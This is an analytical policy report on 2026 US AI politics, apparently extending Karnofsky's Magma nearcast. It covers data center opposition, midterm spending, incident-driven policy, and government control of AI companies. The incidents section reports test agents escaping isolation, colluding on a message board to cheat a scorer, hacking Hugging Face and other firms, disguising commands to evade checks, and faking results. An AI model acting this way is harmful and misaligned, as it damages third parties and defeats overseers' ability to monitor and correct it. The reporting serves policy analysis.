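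The pause affected fewer real projects than headlines implied. Developers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record demand, but the regulator's chair had said in June that much of that demand would never materialize. In September ERCOT put only 204 projects, totaling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier. Mondaq reports that six large projects were due to switch on in the first quarter of 2027 and perhaps 17 in the second. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), the order may not have covered projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's area, or projects with their own power plants and no grid connection.

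### Money and votes in the midterms

NDTV Profit reported that two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, funded partly by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules.

| Network | Spending | Candidates for Congress who won |
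|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

The win rates don't measure influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. The clearest direct contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost even though Public First spent more. The victory also led OpenAI employees to object so strongly that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

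Both networks then largely stayed out of the general election. An Intercept analysis of official filings, summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. One late exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where a committee linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican incumbent, who lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent about $224 million in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

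Data centers were prominent in two of the Democrats' biggest wins. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won the Senate seat. In Texas, Abbott had promised to make the state the center of AI development before he ordered the audit. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who pledged a moratorium when she takes office in January. But Democrats gained ground almost everywhere and picked up 262 seats in state legislatures. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that calling this an AI election was "wish-casting".

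Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests that the issue may affect votes, but some people may have adopted the view because their party's candidates held it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a local data center but still voted Republican, so for them, at least, the issue was not a priority.

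Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in the House. But as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, federal AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a president can veto it. Public opposition can therefore block construction in many places long before it leads to a federal agency able to test AI models.

### The precedent of nuclear power

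American opposition to nuclear power shows how protest can raise the cost of a technology that the federal government supports. When the utility LILCO announced a reactor at Shoreham, on Long Island, in the mid-1960s, it expected to spend about $75 million and open the plant in 1973. By the time the plant closed in 1989, it had cost about $6 billion and had never sold power commercially. Inflation accounts for little of this eightyfold increase, since prices roughly tripled between the announcement and the end of construction in the mid-1980s.

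Residents first drew out the federal licensing hearings, and LILCO got its construction permit only in 1973. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, federal regulators demanded emergency plans for the area around each plant, which normally required help from local officials. In 1983 Suffolk County declared that safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in the planning, and the governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county. Federal regulators eventually licensed the plant anyway, but by then LILCO had agreed with the state to close it.

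Delay was expensive because LILCO had borrowed to build. For example, a utility that has borrowed $3 billion at 12% interest pays $360 million in interest for every extra year before it can sell electricity. Regulators also kept changing the safety rules during construction, so builders had to redo finished work.

Protest was only part of the cause. New York's regulators found that LILCO had wasted about $1.4 billion at Shoreham. Nationally, growth in electricity demand fell sharply after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates made every large project more expensive. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering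 and supervision. Some of that expense came from new safety rules, which protest had helped bring about, so the effect of protest can't be neatly separated from the other causes.

Political institutions also mattered. In 1986 the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared antinuclear movements in four democracies and argued that American courts, hearings and local governments gave protesters many ways to delay a plant. France also had large protests, but its centralized state gave protesters few such openings and kept building plants.

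The effect on AI is likely to be smaller for two reasons. Shoreham had to serve Long Island, while a company can train a model in another state or country. Most local bans also stop a data center before the developer has spent much. The Texas grid pause is more like Shoreham, because it can stop a finished data center from switching on when it may be full of chips that lose value every month.

### Heavy use and shallow opposition

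On one view, the opposition to AI is mostly the familiar reluctance to live next to large, noisy facilities, and it will fade once companies pay for their own power and water. Americans say they are worried about AI but keep using it. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide at 100 million in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. People have also distrusted social media companies for years, yet Congress has passed few laws to restrain them.

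The ballot results are weak evidence against that view, because rejecting a local data center doesn't limit voters' access to ChatGPT, as a law delaying the next version would. But heavy use doesn't prove consent either. Americans' electricity use kept rising while they turned against nuclear plants. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless", and when he told them that these buildings run GPS and Netflix, some replied that both already worked fine.

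A few opponents feel far more strongly. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a threat from a man previously linked to Stop AI, a protest group that says it is committed to nonviolence. Threats like this could lead companies to share less with outsiders, including the evaluators whom Magma's plan would let in.

### What a nearcast would change

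Magma's computing power would depend on where it could build, so public opposition could reduce it. The effect would be small within a year, since developers have already ordered that year's capacity, but it could be larger over several years. Suppose a country's computing power would otherwise grow 2.2-fold a year, as in the earlier example of slower investment, and opposition blocks a fifth of each year's additions, none of which move elsewhere in the country. Computing power then grows 1 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.96-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes 41 months instead of 35.

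After one year, America would have 11% less computing power than it otherwise would have, which is small compared with its roughly sixteenfold advantage over China. The effect on competition among American companies may be greater, because sites with approvals and power are becoming more valuable, according to the National Law Review. If Magma already has such sites, opposition protects it from newcomers, and if it does not, its rivals gain. Magma could also build abroad, but President Trump threatened after the election to penalize American companies that do so. A plan that assumes Magma's most dangerous models will stay under American law should therefore treat local opposition as one of the pressures to move them abroad.

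Public support for a delay is harder to estimate. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72% of respondents preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Neither question specified how long a delay would last or what people would give up for it. If Magma wanted public backing for a year's wait, it would need to know how many people would still support the wait after hearing that a Chinese company might develop such AI first.

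Legislators may also respond to this anger with rules aimed at the wrong danger. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. That may be good water policy, but it applies equally to data centers that stream films and those that train frontier models, and it doesn't require companies that meet the limit to show whether their models deceive people. Scarcer computing power might even hurt safety research, which competes with training for the same chips.

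Some safety advocates hope to recruit the movement against data centers. Their best opportunity may not last long, because companies can grant much of what the movement wants. In July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centers pay for their own grid upgrades. If it becomes law and companies also stop drawing on local water, many opponents will have got what they wanted, and those who remain will be closer to the 13% who distrust AI itself.

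## AI incidents and the policy reactions they trigger

Opposition to data centers grew over more than a year, but an accident can change a government's priorities in a day. Karnofsky mentioned this only in passing, but political scientists have long studied how governments react to accidents. In 2026, AI companies disclosed enough incidents to allow a first comparison.

### How accidents change policy

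John Kingdon gave the standard account of policy change in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on interviews with officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington. He thought policy changes when three largely independent streams meet. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups. When the three meet, a window for change opens, usually briefly. An accident supplies only the problem, so if nobody has a workable proposal ready, or the people in power dislike it, the window closes without a change in policy.

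In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or points to greater harm to come, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time. He found that after earthquakes, an organized community of scientists and engineers pressed Congress for changes they had already worked out. Hurricanes also did great damage but led to less discussion of new policy, and fewer such advocates pressed for change after them.

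Earlier accidents also give some idea of how long a binding response takes.

| Event | Binding response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | Law on liability for oil spills | 17 months |
| Accidents at American government laboratories, 2014 | Pause in federal funding for some virus experiments | About 4 months |
| Ransom attack on Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Agency order that pipeline operators report cyberattacks | 3 weeks |
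| The same attack | Law requiring reports from all critical infrastructure | 10 months |

Agencies acted within weeks or months when they already had the authority. The White House could pause the virus experiments because the government funded them, and Evans and Muldoon (2021) connect the 2014 accidents with the expansion of a policy that had covered only influenza research. Congress took longer, and its laws did not always take effect immediately. The agency in charge of the 2022 reporting law missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules.

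The oil spill most closely resembles the current dispute over AI. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for about fifteen years, partly because members disagreed over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. The spill made the deadlock too embarrassing to continue, and the states kept their stricter laws.

### The dispute about warning shots

A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to alert people to a larger danger without being the catastrophe itself. Some people who fear an AI takeover have hoped that a warning shot would make governments respond sensibly. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against this hope in October 2022 in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, using Covid as his evidence.

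In early 2021 Soares advised colleagues to get governments to restrict gain-of-function research, which alters microbes in ways that can make them more dangerous, as practice for AI. He thought this should be far easier than restricting AI, because few people profit from such research, governments often fund it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. Yet he judged the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". He concluded that anyone who expects governments to do better after an AI warning shot has to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more influential by then.

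Several people replied to the same post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Covid is only one example and that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, though he put the chance of a sane response to AI at only about 10%. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban if nobody wants them, which suggests that AI would be hard to restrict. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah had never expected much from governments but hoped that a warning shot would change how AI companies behave. Thomas Larsen put the chance that a warning shot would shift resources toward alignment at about 80%.

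Covid has since become a weaker example for Soares. In May 2025 President Trump ordered new limits on federal funding for gain-of-function research. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, connects this crackdown with the argument over whether Covid came from a laboratory. The response took five years, and scientists were still disputing where the virus came from. If transformative AI is less than five years away, a response that slow would be little better for Magma than none.

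*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists the conditions for an effective warning shot. It has to come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly, surprise people, and be clearly attributable to AI. It also has to turn people against further AI development, and someone must have a policy ready. Most of the imagined disasters fail at least one condition. For example, people might never prove that AI helped make a virus, and a cyberattack might persuade governments to buy more AI for defense.

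### The July attack and later disclosures

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on an isolated computer, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during training in May, agents found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. One team noticed in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage in early July did not realize what the messages meant. They closed some gaps and resumed the tests, and within days the agents had found others.

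Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that between July 7 and 13 about 1,200 agents used a shared message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attackers ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took some private data. The agents could already produce the answers to their test tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had found those answers, and most of the attackers wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

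Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know whose agent it was (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI linked the breach to its models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

Ajeya Cotra, who invented Magma, was another of the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She found commands disguised as other commands in about 7% of the agents' records. The agents did this to fool the scorer, but the same tricks could fool people, and she fears that later agents will hide so well that this will be the last clear warning.

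Cotra's fear depends on another jump in how ambitious and deceptive agents are, and some evidence counts against that fear. Some agents refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong. OpenAI also reports that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. The incident is therefore strong evidence about how agents behave in tests without safeguards, but weaker evidence about how they behave in products.

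Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on July 30 that Claude had broken into three organizations, KTVU reports. Meta disclosed on August 5 that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test. On September 18 Google admitted that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. In October it emerged that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases in which agents worked against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

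The July attack was sudden, surprised even the experts who investigated it, and was undeniably carried out by AI. But it hurt nobody and caused no visible disruption, whereas the Colonial Pipeline attack left drivers in the American Southeast queuing for fuel.

### What governments did by December

The table counts days from July 21, when OpenAI identified itself.

| Date in 2026 | Days | Reaction | Legal force |
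|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | 2 | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | None unless it passes; in committee in late November |
| Early September | About 50 | Senator Josh Hawley sends OpenAI 16 questions | A request for answers |
| September 14 | 55 | Press reports of a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models | None |
| September 29 | 70 | AI companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary |
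| October 4 | 75 | President Trump sets up the Super Intelligence Force | Advises the president |
| November 19 | 121 | Representative Lori Trahan outlines a revised FRONTIER Act, with wider incident reporting | None |

IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) describes Hawley's letter, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes the Senate draft. The Accord commits companies to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). The task force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to make recommendations, so its report is due in February 2027. One question before it is whether the law should require companies to report breaches and attempts to get around safeguards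 (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

Reuters reported on September 30 that an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition regulator, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry could lead to enforcement under existing law. But Axios reported that it began before OpenAI's disclosure, so the attack cannot have caused it.

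On December 4, four and a half months after the disclosure, Congress had not agreed on the core of a federal law or on whether it should override state laws (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). The existing binding rules were older than the attack. California had enacted its law on frontier AI in September 2025, and New York had passed one that takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's 2024 AI Act allowed the European Commission, from August 2026, to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and to fine them.

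The companies reacted faster than the governments, as Hubinger and Shah had expected. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work within weeks. Kingdon's theory helps explain the slower response in Washington. The problem was obvious, and proposals were available. In June, Amodei had called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). But political support was missing, because Trump preferred what he called self-policing and the Republicans who controlled Congress had mostly focused on innovation.

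That will partly change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. They will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to quickly determine the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response.

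A scandal at the chip maker Nvidia suggests how fast Washington can act when an agency already has the power to do so. On October 29 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad, and a week later it put seven Southeast Asian companies on a trade blacklist (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The department may have planned the rule before the scandal. No agency had comparable powers over what an AI company tests on its own computers.

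Events in 2026 support Soares's view of governments and his critics' view of companies, though it is too early to rule out government action. The oil-spill law took 17 months, and the same interval from July 2026 ends in December 2027.

### Putting reactions into a plan

A planner can treat government reactions as endogenous without predicting any particular law. Suppose that serious AI incidents happen independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* a year, and that each has a chance *q* of leading to a binding rule. The rule takes effect *d* years after the incident, and it helps only if it arrives within *T* years, before the decisive period is over. Incidents that lead to a rule then occur at a rate of *r* × *q* a year, and only those in the first *T* − *d* years count. The chance that at least one rule arrives in time is

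1 − exp(−*r* × *q* × (*T* − *d*)),

provided that *T* is greater than *d*. If it is not, the chance is zero.

With invented values of four incidents a year, a 10% chance for each and a nine-month lag, the chance is 39% for a *T* of two years and about 10% for one year. Halving the horizon cuts the chance by three quarters because the lag takes up most of the shorter period. The next table changes one value at a time.

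| Assumption | One year left | Two years left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10% | 39% |
| Each incident is twice as likely to bring a rule | 18% | 63% |
| The lag falls from nine months to three | 26% | 50% |
| Companies hide half of the incidents | 5% | 22% |

If little time is left, shortening the lag helps more than making each incident more persuasive. With these numbers, the two help equally when *T* is 15 months. Drafting a bill before the next incident and giving an agency powers in advance both shorten the lag. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends such preparation, especially for ambiguous incidents.

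The formula also applies to the earlier choice between technical work in the lab (A) and building state capacity (B), where B became better once the chance of state intervention passed 47%. If a binding rule counts as intervention, the 39% chance of one within two years favors A. Raising *q* from 10% to 13% increases that chance to 48%, which favors B. Magma could raise *q* that much itself by publishing findings from its own incidents.

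The 2026 record is weak evidence about the value of *q*. Four companies disclosed break-ins within two months, and no binding rule had followed by December. If each disclosure independently had a 10% chance of leading to a rule, there would still be a 66% chance that none of the four did. With a nine-month lag, the earliest rule would not take effect until April 2027.

The four incidents were also not independent. Anthropic was searching its old test runs shortly after OpenAI's announcement, and officials probably treated them all as a single problem. The formula may therefore count one chance four times.

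It also gives every incident the same weight, though an attack that cut off a city's water would have a far higher *q* than twenty unfinished visa forms. Fatigue would lower *q* over time. If *q* starts at 10% and halves after each incident, the total chance of a rule never rises above 19%, however long the planner waits. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* expects something like this with cyberattacks, which people have grown used to. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that an event persuades mainly people who had already worked out what it would mean. *q* therefore depends on how many officials somebody has briefed beforehand.

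### Rules that miss the problem

A timely rule can also be ineffective. As introduced, the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the July attack that prompted it. The bill would require large developers to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut down their systems. But it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to other people (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). The July attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

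Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in losses or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). No disclosed incident has come close to that. A regulator would have had to persuade the judge that the July attack foreshadowed a much worse one. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting, and the Senate draft would override state AI laws. A hurried Congress could therefore replace rules that work with weaker ones. In the formula, if only half of new rules are useful, *q* halves and the two-year chance of a useful rule falls to 22%.

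### Secrecy

Some reactions leave outsiders knowing less. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House decided not to publish its framework for overseeing advanced models, and the companies that helped with it were working largely from memory. The framework included no process for reporting publicly on incidents that models cause before their release, the kind that happened in July. Clayton has since told companies to report harms, but reports to the government do not necessarily reach other developers or the public.

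Companies also control what investigators see. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI's own timeline shows agents gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters on July 19. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that, apart from noted exceptions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. One reader on LessWrong still thought the terms were too restrictive and wanted a law giving investigators the same access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

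Google disclosed its May break-ins only after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal. A company that cares only about its own losses has good reason to wait like this. If it would lose 10 by disclosing an incident and 30 by being caught hiding one, it will disclose only when it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in three. A law that punishes honest reports increases the loss from disclosing and makes silence more attractive. It also discourages the kind of search through old records that Anthropic did.

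In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. AI companies could have a similar arrangement for incidents found in their own tests, with heavy penalties for concealment. The exemption would need limits so that a company could not escape liability for a careless test by reporting it afterwards.

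## Government control and nationalization of AI companies

Magma, the fictional AI company in Karnofsky's nearcast, remains private throughout, and its leaders choose which governments to help. Real AI companies have had less freedom. In 2026 the American government blacklisted Anthropic, asked OpenAI to delay a model, and considered buying shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Officials had no AI safety law to use, so they relied on powers Congress had given them for other purposes or made requests that a company would find hard to refuse.

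In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted a process like this and called it soft nationalization, meaning growing state control over private AI companies without state ownership. They expected officials to add measures one by one as AI became more important to national security, and to take over the companies only as a last resort. Their argument depends on separating control from ownership, since a government can decide what a company may do without owning any of it, and a 10% stake need not give it a say in the company's decisions.

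### The levers, from weakest to strongest

| Lever | Legal basis in the United States | What officials control |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Ordinary purchasing law | Which uses a company must allow its government customer |
| Pre-release review | Voluntary agreements | When a model reaches the public |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Two procurement laws | Whether agencies and contractors may use a company's products in government work |
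| Defense Production Act | A 1950 law on industrial mobilization | Which orders companies fill first, and possibly who gets scarce chips |
| Equity stake | Negotiated deals, sometimes tied to federal grants | Very little, unless the shares carry special rights |
| Officials inside companies | None for AI, though banking law gives supervisors a similar role | What the government knows and, if the officials have a veto, what the company does |
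| One central project | Funding from Congress, perhaps with the Defense Production Act | Training, staff, security and deployment |
| Ownership | An act of Congress, with compensation for the owners | Everything |

This ordering is rough, because how much control a lever gives depends on its terms. In 2025 the government demanded a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel before it would approve the company's sale to a Japanese buyer. The share cost the government nothing, and it lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants or moving jobs abroad. The government's much larger stake in the chip maker Intel gives it no such veto.

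Pre-release review can work without legal power. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, although no federal law requires developers to get approval before a release. Such a request slows only the company that receives it, so its competitors gain on it. To delay everyone, officials would have to ask all the leading developers to wait.

The Defense Production Act is potentially much stronger. Under it, the president can compel companies to accept contracts for national defense and can control how suppliers distribute essential materials. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that a president might use the second power to give a government project so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would still belong to their shareholders. She adds that lawyers dispute whether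 this use of the act is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. President Biden used the act more modestly in 2023, ordering companies to report their plans and test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order did not require any particular test, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most complete example of soft nationalization began as a disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon started using Claude in 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. Anthropic refused to let anyone use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful use" without these exceptions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, talks broke down in September 2025 over putting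 Claude on a department-wide platform. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions, but he thought current models were too unreliable to run weapons on their own.

Shortly before the deadline the Pentagon had set in February 2026, Amodei said the Pentagon was threatening both to label the company a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the restrictions. He called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as dangerous to national security and the other as essential to it.

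On February 27, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. They also forbade defense contractors to do any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials had traditionally reserved for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

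Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |
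| Position in late November | Anthropic has a permanent injunction | Designation in force, Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

On March 26 the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures while the case continued. Her order (Lin (2026)) left the Pentagon free to switch to another AI supplier by lawful means. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation while its case continued. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war (the United States was then fighting Iran).

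Lin's final ruling in August went further. She found that § 3252 covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She also found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing them (Huamani (2026)). She called the evidence they submitted to justify their actions "slim".

The Washington court reached the opposite result under the other law, which mentions anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held them irrelevant because the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the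 law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using it.

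### What the dispute cost and what it changed

The surviving measure costs Anthropic little, since the whole Pentagon contract was worth about a quarter of 1% of the company's $81 billion run rate in October. The ban announced in February could have been far worse, because Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power. If they had taken the ban literally, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A supply-chain law written to keep hostile parts out of weapons could then have shut down a frontier developer within weeks. Lin's injunction came 27 days after the announcement, but a company in Magma's position could not count on a judge acting that quickly.

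The appeals court's reasoning may matter more for safety plans than the money. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that officials may now be able to use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with an agency's plans. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and these safety restrictions change a model's behavior in the same way as restrictions added for ethical reasons. The ruling does not order anyone to remove such safeguards, but it makes keeping them riskier when an agency objects. A developer with more government business than Anthropic might agree to remove them.

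Congress may limit the power to designate companies. By late July, the defense bill for the next fiscal year included a provision that would bar officials from designating a domestic company merely because it declined contract terms.

The government also rewards companies. On November 15 The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Anthropic, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report (CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*). The Commerce Department then selected 33 groups of companies to sell American AI abroad. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead these groups, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Members can receive faster export licenses, help from officials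 abroad and access to federal financing, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. Although the program isn't meant as a means of control, a company that depends on the Commerce Department for export licenses has a reason to agree to the department's other requests.

### Equity stakes

The Trump administration has acquired shares in 41 companies, which CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* calls unprecedented. In August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion, using federal support that Intel had already won but not yet received. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* notes that Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat or right to inside information.

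Intel's board seems to have thought it had to accept the deal. Documents from a shareholder lawsuit show that a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*). The chief financial officer was also advised that refusing would have consequences. The government could press Intel without voting shares because it controlled the company's grants.

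Trump raised the same idea for Nvidia on November 24, a day after its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive following pressure from the White House. He said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the company. By early December, nobody had raised the proposal with Nvidia, and officials had not settled the size or structure of the stake. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned against the idea, according to *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026).

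Two proposals would give the public a share of AI developers. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) describes reports from July that Altman had discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI and wanted other leading developers to contribute similar stakes to a public fund. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake. At the price of Anthropic's share sale, 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion.

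Even Sanders's figure might not give the government control of Anthropic, where the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If all the other shares voted equally and the government owned half of them, it would have about a quarter of the votes. A law could give the government's shares more power, but then control would depend more on the voting rules than on the percentage owned.

Owning shares could also make officials less willing to order a delay. If a safety delay cut Anthropic's value by 10%, a 5% government stake would lose $7.5 billion, which is trivial next to federal spending of about $7 trillion a year. The political damage could be larger, because Trump regularly boasts about Intel's rising share price, and a president who does that would find it awkward to announce a measure that lowers the price of shares the government owns.

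### The argument over one central project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would start some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. He imagined companies joining more or less voluntarily, in an arrangement like the Pentagon's with its big weapons makers. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. No such project existed as of December 2026, though Aschenbrenner's dates had not yet passed.

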